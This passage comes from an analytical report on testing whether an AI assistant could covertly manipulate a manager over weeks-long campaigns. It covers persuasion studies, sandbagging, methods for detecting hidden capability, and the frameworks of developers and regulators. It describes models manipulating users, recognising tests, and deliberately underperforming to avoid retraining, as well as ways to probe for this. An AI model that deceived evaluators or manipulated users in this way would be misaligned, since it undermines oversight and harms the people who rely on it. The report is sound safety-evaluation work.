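On investments, the model beat the cards on three of the four measures of belief and behaviour. On health, when the model had a covert goal but no instruction to use manipulative cues, it was worse than the cards at strengthening a view that participants already leaned towards. A developer who had tested only that case might have concluded that the model was less persuasive than the cards. But the cards were unusually effective on health, which could explain part of the difference.

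Results also varied by country. In 22 of 24 comparisons, participants in India differed significantly from those in the United Kingdom or the United States. A test on American office workers would therefore be poor evidence of how an assistant would affect the company's staff in India.

Counting manipulative messages is easier than measuring whether they influence people, but it cannot replace that measurement. In the public policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative cue when its instructions asked for such cues, compared with 8.8% when it was given only the goal. But the two versions changed people's policy views and behaviour about equally.

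### Testing the model with all the help it could have

A test of the manager's assistant has to include the memory and scaffolding it could have when people use it. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), evaluators try to add appropriate scaffolding and computing power so that their results also reflect the systems people are likely to build with the model.

For a campaign, the test version should at least have a summary of every earlier conversation, the date and time, reminders of its persona, and an agenda that it can write and revise. These are ordinary features, and in Goel and Zhu's simulation, short summaries were enough to keep two of the three models believable through forty episodes. The evaluators should also let the model prepare before each conversation, because a deployed assistant might prepare while the manager is away.

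Evaluators could also give the model a plan written by an expert. If the model fails even then, the evidence for inability is stronger. If it succeeds, they have to run the test again with the model's own plan.

The model must also be willing to take part. Developers usually train models to avoid manipulation, and a refusal is not evidence that a model is unable to manipulate. Dassanayake and colleagues suggest testing a version that has learned to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones, or training a version specifically to manipulate. They also warn that people are harder to persuade when they know they are in a manipulation study, which is one reason to hide the assistant's side objective from participants, as far as an ethics board allows.

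An indirect argument, which relies on a missing ability, needs even more care because strength elsewhere can offset weak coherence. Under the survival formula, a model that makes a serious slip in 20% of contacts, but is so likeable that the manager forgives nine slips in ten, survives 55% of thirty-contact campaigns. A steadier model that slips in only 5% of contacts, but is forgiven only half the time, survives 47%. A test that counted only slips would wrongly rate the steadier model as more likely to survive a campaign. Evaluators would have to either set the pass mark for coherence on the assumption that the model is excellent at everything else, including reading people, or measure the abilities together.

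### When a model fails on purpose

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance in a test. A misaligned model that recognises an evaluation might fail it to avoid further training or restrictions. Dassanayake and colleagues note that the problem is especially serious for manipulation, because deceiving the evaluators is itself a kind of manipulation. They cite evidence from 2025 that some leading models could recognise tests, and reports of sandbagging from several developers.

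A failed test is much weaker evidence of inability if the model might have failed on purpose. Suppose an evaluator thinks it equally likely that a model can or cannot run the campaign, and that a capable model that tries its best would fail the test only 5% of the time. After a failure, the chance that the model is capable falls from 50% to about 5%. But if a capable model would fail on purpose half the time, the chance falls only to about 34%. Recruiting more participants doesn't fix this, since a model can fail on purpose with all 4,600.

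A model with poor coherence could still sandbag consistently for six weeks. A disposition to hold back whenever a conversation looks like a test would be enough, and it would not require a plan or memory.

Dassanayake and colleagues describe several ways to check whether a model is hiding an ability. Evaluators can vary the setting and the signs of monitoring, and look for sudden improvements when the model seems to think nobody is watching. They can add random noise to the model's parameters. A model that lacks the ability should get gradually worse, whereas one that is hiding it may improve at first, because the noise disrupts the hiding before it damages the ability. They can also force the model to vary its answers, which makes it harder to underperform consistently. As of July 2025, the researchers did not think these methods could give complete assurance.

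These checks are also hard to apply to a long campaign. Each level of noise would need its own group of participants for six weeks, and noise might damage the model's ability to stay on course as well as its ability to hide. Evaluators could run the checks with simulated managers first, but a model may recognise a test more easily when the manager is simulated.

### How long the claim would last

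Even a well-run test describes only the model and software that evaluators tested. Suppose a campaign is ten times as long as the model's task horizon. If the horizon doubles every d months, a gap of G times closes after

d × log₂(G) months

A tenfold gap takes about 3.32 doublings to close, or about 13 months if the doubling time is four months. It would take about 12 months with the 3.6-month doubling time that Faisal reports, and about 23 months with a doubling time of seven months.

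The inability claim would fail long before the model's horizon reached the length of the campaign, because the chance of success would be 50% at that point and the suggested limit is 0.1%. On the constant-rate curve, a campaign ten times as long as the horizon has almost exactly a 0.1% chance of success, so a model that only just met the limit would exceed it as soon as its horizon grew. The table follows such a model as its horizon doubles every four months, using the same two curves as before, with k = 1 for the logistic curve.

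| Months after the test | Campaign length compared with horizon | Constant rate | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 times | 0.1% | 9% |
| 4 | 5 times | 3% | 17% |
| 8 | 2.5 times | 18% | 29% |
| 12 | 1.25 times | 42% | 44% |
| 13.3 | equal | 50% | 50% |

On the constant-rate curve, the chance of success would stay below 0.1% for a year only if the campaign were about 80 times as long as the model's horizon on the day of the test. For ten hours of conversation, that means a horizon of about seven and a half minutes. On the logistic curve, the campaign would have to be about a thousand times as long as the horizon, which puts the limit out of reach for practical purposes. The best models already have software horizons of 16 hours or more, so the claim could hold only if their horizon for manipulation were a tiny fraction of their horizon for software.

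The calculation assumes that the ability to run a campaign improves as fast as the ability to complete software tasks. The evidence on this is mixed. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) found no statistically significant difference between Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in how well they changed people's beliefs and behaviour. But each participant had only one conversation, so the study could not have detected a gain in long-term coherence. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) scored 13 models for manipulative behaviour in simulated conversations. Four of the five models with the highest general ability ratings also had the four highest manipulation scores, although GPT-5.4 had a high rating and a much lower score. These scores measure what models tend to do, which may differ from what they could do.

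It also assumes that nothing else changes. A new memory feature could suddenly close part of the gap without a new model. The gap would lengthen if people became warier of AI advice and shorten if they came to trust their assistants more. Progress in the horizon itself could also slow. A safety case that gave an expiry date would have to state these assumptions and name someone to check them.

Google sets alert thresholds below the level of real concern, to give warning if a model might reach that level before the next assessment. It may test more often or move the thresholds if progress makes the margin too small. It also reassesses a new version of a model if the version has meaningful new capabilities that could undermine the earlier case for safety. If the length of time over which models stay coherent doubled every four months, it would grow eightfold in a year, so the margin would have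 to be very large or the tests very frequent.

### What developers and regulators say about manipulation

In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation to its framework. A model at such a level could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards. A model reaches the manipulation level if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings "over the course of interactions with the model", enough that it could reasonably add to expected harm on a severe scale. This definition could cover a campaign of many conversations, but it doesn't specify how many or over what period. In the April 2026 version, Google still calls the level exploratory.

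The level comes under misuse, so it mainly covers people who use a model to manipulate others. Google tracks a different level for misaligned models, based on whether a model understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. That level's definition doesn't mention manipulation, although an assistant that secretly manipulated the manager might well need both abilities.

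The framework does rely on inability for models that reach none of these levels. Google treats them as acceptable because they should lack the capabilities needed to contribute substantially to severe harm. In November 2025, it applied this rule to manipulation and judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the level. It based that judgement on a study of 610 participants recruited online, in which the model outperformed flashcards on most measures but did not approach the alert threshold. The judgement depended on the size of the effect in one conversation, not on weak coherence over weeks.

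A similar argument appears in the same report's section on sabotage of AI research. External testers found that Gemini 3 Pro did not consistently succeed at complex sabotage with many steps, and Google's experts agreed that it could not yet reliably do such work from start to finish without intervention. This resembles the inability argument about campaigns, but the task is technical and the evidence concerns a model from 2025. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash*, the model card for a later model, includes "multi-week enterprise processes" among the model's intended uses. A developer that recommends a model for such work would find it awkward to argue that the model cannot stay on course for six weeks, although an intended use is not a measurement.

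The March 2026 studies are much larger than the 2025 one, but they too cover a single conversation per person. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, cautions that behaviour in a controlled setting does not necessarily predict behaviour in the real world. Google DeepMind plans to study audio, video and images next, along with agentic capabilities, meaning a model's ability to act through tools over several steps. Testing agentic capabilities could bring its studies closer to a campaign. Tests that use simulated people can be even shorter. Each conversation in the benchmark by Yue and colleagues lasted four turns.

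Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on Claude Opus 4.6's limits in long-term planning, but it applied the argument to harmful action in general, not to manipulation campaigns.

Akbulut and colleagues list OpenAI's Model Spec of December 2025 among the public documents that refer to harmful manipulation or related ideas. The Model Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, so it could support an argument that a model will not manipulate people, but not an argument that it cannot.

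According to Akbulut and colleagues, both the EU's AI Act and its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models define harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. Article 5 of the Act, for example, bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Such a definition applies whether the harm came from one conversation or thirty, so it gives developers no reason to leave long campaigns out of their assessments. But a developer that has tested only single conversations has little evidence about the harm that thirty could do.
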